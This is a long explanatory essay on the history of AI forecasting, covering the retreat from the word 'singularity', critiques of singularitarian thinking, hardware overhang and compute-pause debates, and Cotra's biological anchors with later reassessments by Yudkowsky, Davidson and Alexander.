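In August 2010 Demis Hassabis gave a talk in San Francisco about different approaches to building AGI (JPT, *DeepMind and Google*). He founded the AI company DeepMind that year with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg had brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, according to *Book Review*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about DeepMind. Thiel became an investor. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*,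 also credits Yudkowsky with helping to connect the company with Thiel, and with inspiring one of its founders.

The man who made the introduction had given up building AI because he thought it too dangerous, but he helped finance DeepMind, a company whose purpose was to build it. It is hard to tell how much the introduction mattered, since Hassabis might have found money elsewhere. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI's founders set up their own laboratory in 2015, partly as a counterweight.

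### Why safety writers dropped the word

The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. The main reason was that Singularity University, an education company Kurzweil had helped to found, had acquired the Summit the month before. MIRI (2013) explained that it had agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two organizations. Market research also influenced the choice, because researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organization whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The new name suited its growing focus on technical work.

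The announcement did not criticize the word "singularity", but some readers were glad the institute had dropped it. One wrote in the LessWrong discussion *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* that the word had "pretty much lost its meaning" and gave newcomers odd first impressions.

In 2016, Yudkowsky told the science journalist John Horgan, in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he had stopped using the word "singularity" because it had become "a suitcase word" into which people had packed too many incompatible meanings. He also said that nobody could use Moore's law to predict when AI would arrive, because AI was a software problem. His 1996 essay, by contrast, had based its argument on doublings of computing speed.

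Editors had already begun to replace the word "singularity" in Yudkowsky's older work. His 2008 post "Optimization and the Singularity" became "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion" in MIRI's 2013 book of his debate with Hanson. Bostrom also avoided the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought these arguments to a large audience, and wrote about "superintelligence" and the "intelligence explosion" instead. He complained that people used "singularity" in many senses and that it had picked up "techno-utopian connotations", most of which had nothing to do with his argument.

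The narrower terms made the claims easier to test. Researchers can check whether AI systems are speeding up AI research without deciding whether humans will soon be unable to understand the course of history. The new terms also made the subject more respectable, which helped people who were trying to hire academics.

### Joy's warning

The first widely read warning about these forecasts came from outside the movement. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired* in April 2000, after reading Kurzweil and Moravec. Joy had assumed that Moore's law would end around 2010. Progress in molecular electronics persuaded him that it could last another twenty years, making computers in 2030 about a million times as powerful as those of 2000. He thought that would be enough to build the machines Kurzweil and Moravec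 described.

Joy accepted the trend they described but drew the opposite conclusion. He warned that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology could all copy themselves, so the damage from one mistake or malicious act could spread in a way that a bomb's cannot. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up research into the most dangerous technologies. Kurzweil answered that a broad ban would forfeit enormous benefits and drive the work underground, though he accepted narrow bans, such as one on nanomachines that could reproduce in the wild. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid objected that Joy had treated technology as if it developed on its own, even though laws and public resistance had often changed its course.

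Yudkowsky repeated the standard arguments against relinquishment in 2001, just after he had accepted that AI could be dangerous. In 2008 he still thought the arguments were mostly correct about the harm regulation could do, but he had more sympathy for critics of technology. MIRI has now come around to Joy's position, at least on AI. It holds that the only reasonable response to the danger is to stop AI development altogether until researchers have solved the safety problem.

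### A religion for engineers?

The novelist Ken MacLeod had a character call the singularity "the rapture for nerds" in the late 1990s, after the Christian belief that the faithful will be carried up to heaven. Horgan wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that the singularity was "a religious rather than a scientific vision". In his introduction to the 2016 interview, he compared Yudkowsky's beliefs about machines to a prominent geneticist's belief that Jesus rose from the dead. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec and Kurzweil had kept the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, in which people who feel trapped in a flawed world expect a perfect world where they will live in purified bodies.

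Some of the evidence supports this. The young Yudkowsky's trust that the singularity could not go wrong resembles faith in providence, and the 1998 post described humanity's death as meaningful, much as a martyr might describe his own. Kurzweil replied that his predictions came from data on the exponential growth of computing. That is a fair answer for the dates he predicted for hardware advances, which anyone can check, but not for the promise of immortality he attached to them.

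The comparison is more useful for explaining why people found the idea attractive than for judging whether it is true. A forecast about computer prices can be correct even if the forecaster has religious motives for making it. The comparison also fits the later safety writers less well. They still expected the end to be near but no longer felt assured of salvation, and MIRI's default forecast is that everyone dies.

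### Gebru and Torres

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more political criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, money and ideas, inherited some of those ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, and drive the race to build AGI. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because engineers test a product against its intended use and such a system has no defined use. They would rather see companies build systems for specific tasks.

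The personal connections are real, as the history of DeepMind shows, and so is some of the link to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In 2023, Bostrom apologized for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians' list in the 1990s.

James Hughes, a former executive director of the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh had already criticized the TESCREAL label in a 2023 essay, when Torres was using it in articles. They compared it to a conspiracy theory and objected that it ignored the many transhumanists on the political left. The label also groups together people with opposite goals, such as those at MIRI, which campaigns to stop AGI, and OpenAI, which is trying to build it. Gebru and Torres could reply that even the warnings helped AGI development, because they persuaded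 investors that AGI was possible and important. Thiel's investment in DeepMind is some evidence for that. The strength of the engineering argument doesn't depend on this history.

### The word returns

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, brought the word back in a June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote. He predicted that 2026 would bring systems that could produce new insights, and 2027 robots that could do useful work in the real world. He expected people to get used to each marvel quickly, so the singularity would happen bit by bit along "one smooth curve".

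Altman borrowed the event horizon metaphor from Vinge's school, but his argument is closer to those of Kurzweil's school, because he said humanity had already crossed the horizon and then predicted the next two years. He also used "singularity" for a process already under way. Almost any continued progress would fit that claim, so it is hard to refute.

Hassabis used the word differently in June 2026, when he said that in ten years people would realize they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). He thought AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster, but he also worried about a "race to the bottom" among AI companies and called for regulation quick enough to keep up. Three months later Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed that developers improve their models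 more slowly, and Altman publicly agreed.

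## What follows if the hardware arrives long before the software?

Vinge expected the software for a thinking machine to take longer than the hardware. Computers would keep improving, so whoever finished the program could run it on machines far more powerful than it needed. AI safety writers call this a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it as having enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time somebody develops the software. The hardware doesn't have to be idle, as long as its owners can switch it to the new program. In the opposite case, the software is ready while hardware is still expensive, so the first powerful AI costs a great deal and remains rare.

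### Late but sudden

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, and Anders Sandberg worked out what this implies for the forecasts. They started from an argument they found in Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge: hardware more powerful than the brain will become cheap within several decades, the software will probably follow within another two decades, and human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

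Critics such as Lanier usually attack the second step, from hardware to software. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of a conference talk, Sandberg (2010) reported that the evidence for this step was mixed. Better hardware had clearly helped with chess and computer vision. But since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. Sandberg suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that researchers had to do one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably could not achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten.

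Shulman and Sandberg then asked what would happen in each case. If hardware is the obstacle, somebody builds the first human-level AI as soon as a project can afford a large enough computer. The program takes up most of that computer, so its developers can't run many more copies until they get better hardware, and an intelligence explosion starts at about the pace of Moore's law. If software is the obstacle, computers become powerful enough for human-level AI years before anyone can write the program. Once developers find the last insight they need, they can immediately run many copies, or faster and larger versions.

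Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual singularity, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He thought it was hard to argue coherently for one that was both late and gradual. On this view, slow progress is not reassuring, because a breakthrough after decades of disappointment would surprise most societies, leave little time to make the AIs "docile", and reward whoever took the biggest risks to be first.

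He considered deliberately slowing Moore's law, but asked who would want to do that. Another possibility was to speed up work on brain emulation so that the first emulations would arrive while computing power was still scarce. That could also fail, because if neuroscience held up the work, emulations would still arrive when computing power was abundant.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made the overhang part of his case for a fast takeoff. He argued that if programmers took a long time to find one key insight, an AI might jump from below human level to far above it once they did. He also tentatively concluded that faster hardware progress was undesirable, partly for this reason.

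### A million copies

If a human-level program needs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, then machines with a total capacity of 10<sup>21</sup> could run a million copies at human speed. They could also run fewer copies faster, such as a thousand that each think a thousand times as fast as a person.

The later the software arrives, the larger the overhang. Suppose total computing power doubles every two years, and developers finish the software when that total is 10<sup>15</sup> ops, just enough to run one copy. They would have to wait 40 years to run a million. If they finished the software 40 years later instead, they could run a million copies as soon as they installed them.

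A million copies would not do a million times as much research, because they would duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include such diminishing returns in their model of AI research. A common way to represent them is to assume that *n* researchers produce *n*<sup>λ</sup> times as much as one, where λ is less than 1. Davidson has used 0.4 as his median for λ, though he said there was not much evidence to pin it down. If speed has no such drawback, the same computing power gives these results:

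| Copies | Speed of each, compared with a person | Research, compared with one person |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | about 250 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 16,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Under this formula, speed increases research output far more than the number of copies does, because a fast mind also gets through sequential steps sooner. Salamon (2011), also of the Singularity Institute, put speed first among four reasons to expect a rapid transition after human-level AI. But the last row is unrealistic, because it can be hard to spread one program across many machines, as Moravec found with 4,096 processors, and a fast thinker still has to wait for experiments. With λ at 0.2, which Davidson said another researcher considered possible, the million copies in the first row would do only about 16 times as much research as one person.

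### Would there be any surplus?

The first human-level program may be so inefficient that it uses every machine its developers can get, which would leave no spare hardware, or "overhang", at first. *Computing overhang*, a LessWrong wiki entry, notes that large AI projects can already grow to fill a supercomputer, for example by searching further ahead in chess.

A hardware overhang could still appear later, as people improve the program. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern chess program Stockfish, running on an ordinary personal computer from 1994, plays as well as Deep Blue did. So when Deep Blue won in 1997, people already owned a great many machines that could have matched it with better software. If the computing needed for a task halves every eight months, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for language models, a program that at first needs all the available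 hardware could run as a thousand copies on the same machines in less than seven years.

The AI might also find the improvements itself. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. This suggests that much greater efficiency is physically possible, but doesn't show how quickly anyone could achieve it.

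Another objection is that companies buy computing power as soon as it becomes useful, so no surplus builds up. Recent events fit this well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023. Companies are still short of computing power. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reports that in March 2026, Anthropic began limiting access at busy times and OpenAI closed its video generator to free up computing power. The price of renting the H100, a popular AI chip, had risen by about 30 percent since November.

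These shortages show that the chips are busy, but their owners could still move them to a more valuable program. The objection is stronger against the idea of a long wait followed by one large leap. When companies pay for more computing after every partial success, they keep running their best programs on their best machines, so a series of weaker systems appears before the first human-level one.

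It is also unclear when the hardware passes the human level. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), last updated in 2020, gave a 30 percent chance that computers could already match the brain's calculations per second at a similar cost, a 45 percent chance that this would happen by 2040, and a 25 percent chance that it would happen later.

### Training a model and running it

Shulman and Sandberg assumed that if a lack of hardware delayed AI, little computing power would be left to run extra copies once it arrived. This is true if running the AI takes most of the computing power. Training one of today's language models takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a company can be short of hardware until it finishes training a model and then have enough to run many copies.

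The number of copies follows from a short calculation. Running a model with *N* parameters takes about 2*N* operations for each token it reads or writes, a third of what training takes per token. Suppose that a company trains the model on *D* tokens in *T* seconds, and that each finished copy handles *v* tokens per second. The company's chips perform 6*ND*/*T* operations per second during training, and one copy needs 2*Nv*. If the chips are equally efficient at both jobs, the number of copies they can run is:

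3*D*/(*vT*)

The size of the model cancels out, so it doesn't affect how many copies the company could run. If the company trained the model for 90 days on 1.4 trillion tokens, as many as Chinchilla used, and ran each copy at eight tokens per second, about as fast as people think in words, it could run roughly 68,000 copies. Training on ten times as much text in the same 90 days would take ten times as many chips, which could then run ten times as many copies. Chips usually do less useful work when they run a model than when they train one, so the real numbers would be lower. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) nevertheless expected the hardware that trains a human-level language model to be able to run millions of copies.

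Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. A reader of AI Impacts' blog guessed that eight chips were probably enough to run it. If so, the training chips could have run about 3,000 copies at once, and each copy could have served many users.

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, made a broader estimate for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They estimated that OpenAI's models handled about 19 trillion tokens a day, then divided this by the number of tokens that a day of human work might be worth. They got very different answers depending on how they measured human work:

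| Measure of one person's work | Tokens per day | Equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought, for eight hours | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 uses on software tasks that take people eight hours | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

Their combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The older method of dividing OpenAI's computing power by the brain's, at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, gives only about 100,000. Denain and colleagues stressed that these workers could do only the tasks that AI could already do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees. But the leading AI companies together had only around 10,000 staff. If a later model could do all of an AI researcher's work, even 400,000 such workers would far outnumber the people doing that work now.

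The second row also shows how the gap between training and running could narrow. GPT-5 used between 3 and 33 times as many tokens as a person thinking for the same number of hours. If the first human-level model has to think at great length about each problem to reach that level, its owner will be able to run far fewer copies.

### Would pausing AI create an overhang?

People have used the overhang as an argument against slowing AI down. If the smartest AIs always need a large share of the world's computers, no single breakthrough can suddenly produce thousands of them, and society has time to adapt. But if training paused, chips would keep improving, and developers could make a sudden leap when the pause ended. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that Sam Altman gave this argument in 2023 as a reason for OpenAI to move fast.

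Some people who take the dangers of superintelligence seriously share this concern. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks humanity has not established the safety or legitimacy needed to create superintelligence, but according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he warns that a moratorium could backfire by letting computing power accumulate, or by leaving many developers just below the limit and ready to race. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also lists an overhang among the ways a pause could do harm.

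AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a cap on training leads to a later jump only if the cap ends suddenly or developers find a way around it, and only if they can then catch up to where they would have been without it. Full catch-up is unlikely, because developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one, and because successful models bring in the money and researchers needed for the next. Better algorithms may keep appearing during a pause, though, which would make the jump larger. AI Impacts recommends planning for the end of any cap, perhaps by raising it gradually.

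AI Impacts looked for similar overhangs in other technologies and found none. One reader replied that AI might be different, because progress in most technologies depends on research on the technology itself, while progress in AI may depend on computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses AI development.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modeled the period between an AI that can automate software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, an estimate he took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, but research speed grows only with the square root of computing power. A developer that pauses for 12 months at the start therefore resumes with four times the computing power and makes progress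 twice as fast as it could have before the pause. By Gan's formula, the remaining work then takes about 11 months instead of 18. The developer finishes in month 23, five months later than it would have without the pause but seven months earlier than if it had resumed at the old pace.

Gan found that this acceleration could reduce the risk. If safety research achieves nothing during the pause, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points, while one that begins after month 12.8 raises it. An early pause helps because the wait happens while the model is fairly safe, and the acceleration afterwards shortens the time spent at more dangerous levels. But Gan assumed that the speed of an improvement does not affect how dangerous it is. People who worry about an overhang dispute that assumption, and he acknowledges that faster catch-up could add risk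 if they are right.

His other result is less favorable to long pauses. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two countries that agree to stop when one is six months behind the other. At first, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up by working in secret. After two years of better hardware, it would need less than six months, leaving the other country much less time to discover the cheating and respond. The agreement is sustainable for about 19 months in this scenario. The figures are illustrative, but the direction of the effect follows from letting computing power grow while capabilities stay fixed.

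If Anyone Builds It calls racing ahead "suicidal", because nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe and building more AIs sooner doesn't solve that problem. It also notes that Altman went on to build far more computing hardware, which makes a later overhang larger. That is a fair criticism of Altman, but it leaves open whether a badly planned pause could end in a dangerous jump in AI capability. By July 2026 Altman was talking about the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development.

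The design of a pause affects how much computing power is available when it ends. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. The companies would keep earning revenue from their chips, but they could return the same chips to training when the rule ended. Limiting the supply of chips would restrict the buildup of computing power more directly. In the same group's "Plan A", as Rodriguez and Cox summarize it, countries use a cap-and-trade system to hold the growth of computing power to one doubling a year. Sandberg had asked in 2010 who would want to slow down Moore's law, and by 2026 some AI forecasters wanted to slow the growth of computing power.

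## Can computing trends tell us when transformative AI will come?

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil estimated how fast a computer must be to run a mind, which was a natural question while programmers wrote AI by hand. Training a modern system takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a forecaster now has to estimate how many total operations the training will take and when somebody will be able to pay for them.

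The best-known attempt to forecast transformative AI from computing trends is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who announced it in *Draft report on AI timelines*. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The draft runs to more than 200 pages with its appendices, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, summarized it for lay readers in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* and, with some caveats, found it more informative about transformative AI than any other forecast.

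### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's calculation has four inputs:

1. the number of operations it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020
2. the rate at which better methods lower that number
3. the price of computing
4. the amount that the best-funded project will spend on one training run

The last two determine how many operations the project can afford in a given year. The probability of transformative AI by that year is the probability that the project can afford enough of them.

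Nobody knew the first input, so Cotra used several comparisons from biology, which she called anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computing a human brain does as a person grows up. The evolution anchor is the computing done by the nervous systems of all animals during the evolution of the human brain. Tiny worms called nematodes did more than 90 percent of that computing. She also estimated the computing needed to train an artificial neural network about as powerful as a brain, which fell between these extremes. Another anchor used a network about the size of the human genome.

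Yudkowsky's critique of her method, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), cites her estimates that the brain-sized network would perform about 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second and need about 10<sup>13</sup> updates to train. The total computation also depends on the "horizon", or how long the network must act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. Trainers can check a guess at the next word almost immediately, but may need a year to judge a business plan. If each update takes one second of the network's activity, training takes 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 10<sup>29</sup>, operations. A one-hour horizon multiplies this by 3,600 and a one-year horizon by about 30 million.

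| Anchor | Operations, roughly |
|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Brain-sized network, one-second horizon | 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Brain-sized network, one-hour horizon | 4 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| Brain-sized network, one-year horizon | 3 × 10<sup>36</sup> |
| Evolution | more than 10<sup>40</sup> |

Cotra turned each anchor into a range and gave each range a weight. The weights added up to 90 percent, and she kept the other 10 percent for the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

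Cotra then assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper, companies would spend much more on it, and better methods would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year. At that rate, the computing needed for a fixed result halves about every 2.6 years. Her forecast gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052, according to *Ajeya Cotra*, an entry in an online archive of the blog Astral Codex Ten.

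### Passing the lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor was the first that anyone could test. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, a brain performs 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 32 years. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or twenty times the lifetime anchor, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026).

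GPT-4 did not transform the world, so a lifetime's worth of computing was not enough with the methods of the time. This rules out the simplest version of the anchor, in which a machine learns as efficiently as a child. A child also starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while a network starts from random numbers.

Cotra had expected machines to learn less efficiently than that, about 2.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) worse than the brain, give or take one, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Her central figure raises the lifetime anchor to about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, or sixteen times what GPT-4 used. The anchor also depends on the estimate of the brain's speed. Carlsmith's plausible range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> puts the unadjusted anchor between 10<sup>22</sup>, which GPT-3 had already passed, and 10<sup>26</sup>, which GPT-4 had not reached.

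David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of the blog, found a problem with the adjustment. Cotra had compared human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, and would have produced about the same result twenty years earlier or later.

This matters because her forecast starts from the methods of 2020 and then lowers the requirement every year. Suppose the comparisons actually describe the methods of 2010. If methods improve by 30 percent a year, the ten missing years change the requirement by a factor of 14, which is small next to the other uncertainties. If methods improve threefold a year, the factor is 59,000.

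### Yudkowsky's critique

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. His essay is an imagined debate with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, so their replies are his guesses at what they would say.

He argued that when AI arrives depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing is needed at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the available computing. He illustrated the problem with a joke he called Moore's Law of Mad Science, which states that the minimum IQ required to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if this were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing the minimum IQ today.

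Cotra's biological anchors were meant to estimate how much computation transformative AI would need. Yudkowsky thought biology could not provide that number because brains and machines use resources too differently. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI becomes possible once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this is absurd because they know roughly how brains and chips use energy. He argued that comparing computation seems more reasonable only because people know much less about how brains or machines would use it to think.

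The analogy is a good argument against treating the brain's computing power as a target, but a weaker one against using computing to forecast AI at all. Language models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more computing, and their abilities have no such relationship with electrical power.

Yudkowsky was confident that someone who knew enough could build a mind with less computing than the brain uses. A chip can perform billions of sequential steps per second, compared with perhaps 200 for a neuron, and the brain's computation uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires. But the first people to build an AI might know very little and need far more computing than a brain. The estimate based on the brain could therefore be too high or too low by an unknown amount.

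He saw the same mistake in a series of forecasts, each of which assumed that future engineers would use the methods the forecaster had in mind. Moravec estimated the computing needed to run one brain. Around 2006, someone on the Internet added up all the computing that evolution had used and got about 10<sup>43</sup> operations. Cotra estimated the computing needed to train a brain-sized network. Each forecaster thought the previous one had measured the wrong quantity.

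Yudkowsky did not blame Moravec for leaving out training. In 1988, a programmer wrote a chess program and then ran it. Neural networks with more than a few layers hardly worked. Even in 2007, the leading team in a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings combined 107 models. Nobody had a standard way to get better results by putting the same computing into one larger model.

Yudkowsky also tested against the past Cotra's assumption that better methods halve the computing needed for a task every two to three years. At that rate, AI methods would have become only about fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so anyone with the techniques of 2006 and fifty times the computing should have been able to match the deep learning systems of 2021. Yudkowsky did not believe this. Of his objections, this one has held up best, because it challenged the input that later turned out to be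 furthest off. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues on the transformer also support it.

His other historical argument is weaker. He noted that Cotra's median in 2020 was about thirty years away, which fits Platt's old complaint about AI forecasts. The match is a reason for suspicion, but a sound method could also give thirty years. Yudkowsky's record was no better. In 1999 he called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI to improve itself into a superintelligence, and he once wore a T-shirt painted with the words "Singularity 2005".

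In 2021 he declined to name a year, but acknowledged acting as if AI would probably arrive well before 2050. He advised people to make plans that would work with two years' warning or less. His position is harder to disprove than Cotra's, because she published her numbers.

### An upper bound?

Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific weaknesses critics pointed out. He still found the method useful for setting limits on when transformative AI will arrive, rather than for finding the exact year. On this reading, the anchors give a date by which a known but expensive method should be affordable, and the real date may be earlier if somebody finds a cheaper one.

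A limit of this kind holds only if the compute-heavy method works, and Yudkowsky thought it probably would not. He suspected that the design of the GPT models, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far above GPT-3, perhaps at the level of a future GPT-4. Companies have since built much better systems than GPT-4, but they also added training by trial and error and let models reason for longer before answering, so their success doesn't tell us how far the method he described would have gone. Yudkowsky conceded to his imagined opponents that he could not call the estimate uninformative and also use it to show that AI would arrive sooner.

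In the comments on the essay, Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on computing. Over the history of AI, he wrote, computing had grown by many orders of magnitude and the amount of human research by only a few. More computing also lets researchers run more experiments and find methods that work well on large machines. He thought a forecast should use computing, labor and time together but focus most on computing because it had changed the most.

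Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, questioned the inference, arguing that slow growth in labor doesn't mean methods have stood still, because a constant number of researchers can keep improving them. She asked whether the classic search method used in chess could match the Go program AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of extra computing power.

A comparison of chess programs, also in the comments, suggests how both could be right. A team with modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about 50 times less computing than the winner did, but modern hardware would have mattered more, letting a team win for well under a thousandth of the cost. To reach the standard of 2015, however, a team would have needed newer software, because the old programs could not make good use of the extra computing power. The relative importance of hardware and software therefore depends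 on the level of performance in question, and forecasts about transformative AI concern a level that nobody has reached.

### Davidson's feedback loop

Cotra's model assumed that methods would keep improving at a steady rate until transformative AI arrived. Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. He published his model in 2023, and Epoch AI wrote the code for it. Epoch's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where readers can change the model's assumptions.

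Davidson split research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. In his model, AI takes over more of these tasks as "effective compute" grows. Effective compute is the computing used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. AI's work adds to the total research effort, which leads to better software and chips. These raise effective compute further, although each improvement is harder to find than the last.

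In a simplified model of how automation speeds up research, the work requires many equally important tasks in fixed proportions, and AI can do a fraction *f* of them at almost no cost. Human researchers can then concentrate on the rest, so the work goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating 20 percent of the tasks makes research 25 percent faster, automating 50 percent doubles its speed, and automating 90 percent makes it ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration comes when few tasks are left to automate. A shortage of computing power for experiments could reduce the speedup.

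Davidson had to estimate how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20 percent of tasks to automating all of them. Like Cotra, he based the final requirement on comparisons with biology. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that it would take about three years to get from AI that could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do them all, and no more than another year to reach significantly superhuman AI.

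The feedback brought the date forward by about a decade. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives Davidson's median as 2043, while the AI Futures Project gives it as 2040. Davidson kept most of Cotra's framework, so an error in its biology-based estimate of the computing required, or in its projected growth of computing, would affect his forecast too.

### Which assumption failed?

By 2022, Cotra had shortened her forecast to a median of 2040. Alexander reviewed her report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026, and thought her forecast was probably even shorter by then. He judged that she had been right about a great deal. AI had improved largely through more computing, companies had built enormous data centers, and her estimates of spending and chip prices were close. Her main mistake was to estimate that methods improve by 30 percent a year,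 when the rate in later data was about 200 percent, a tripling each year. She also made the smaller error of leaving out the growing length of training runs.

Cotra had warned readers that, of the four inputs, she had spent the least time on this number. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton. The most efficient 2019 network needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every sixteen months.

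She then chose a slower rate because researchers could aim directly at a narrow test such as image recognition, but not at transformative AI, which didn't exist yet. She also thought transformative AI might require separate progress on several problems, such as vision, language and movement. Both reasons were plausible, but the adjustment made her estimate worse. Alexander attributes the error to the difficulty of the task. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy and researchers had already found most of the simple ways to do it with less computing power, while the most advanced systems still had much more room for improvement.

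Alexander took his figures from *Takeoff Speeds Update*, in which John Crox (2025) put newer data into Davidson's model, but the two accounts differ somewhat. Crox reports that effective compute had been growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in Davidson's original model. Alexander gives 10.7-fold, compared with a forecast of 3.6-fold.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Alexander describes the gap between GPT-3 and the requirement as about twelve orders of magnitude, which puts the requirement at 10<sup>35</sup> operations with the methods of 2020. If effective compute grows by a constant factor *g* each year, crossing the gap takes 12/log<sub>10</sub>(*g*) years:

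| Annual growth in effective compute | Years to cross the gap | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (original model, Crox) | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold (forecast, Alexander) | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold (newer data, Alexander) | 12 | 2032 |
| 12-fold (newer data, Crox) | 11 | 2031 |

These dates only illustrate the effect, because growth varied in both forecasters' models. They still support Alexander's claim that correcting a single input would have changed the forecast almost completely. Replacing 30 percent with 200 percent raises his forecast from 3.6-fold to 8.3-fold, which closes the gap by 2033. When Crox updated the full model and also allowed for the small share of research that AI could already do, the model predicted that AI would automate the whole economy around 2030.

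Alexander noted that the corrected date fits what many forecasters now expect, but this agreement doesn't show that any of the forecasts is right. The calculation still relies on a requirement of 10<sup>35</sup> operations, which nobody has been able to test.

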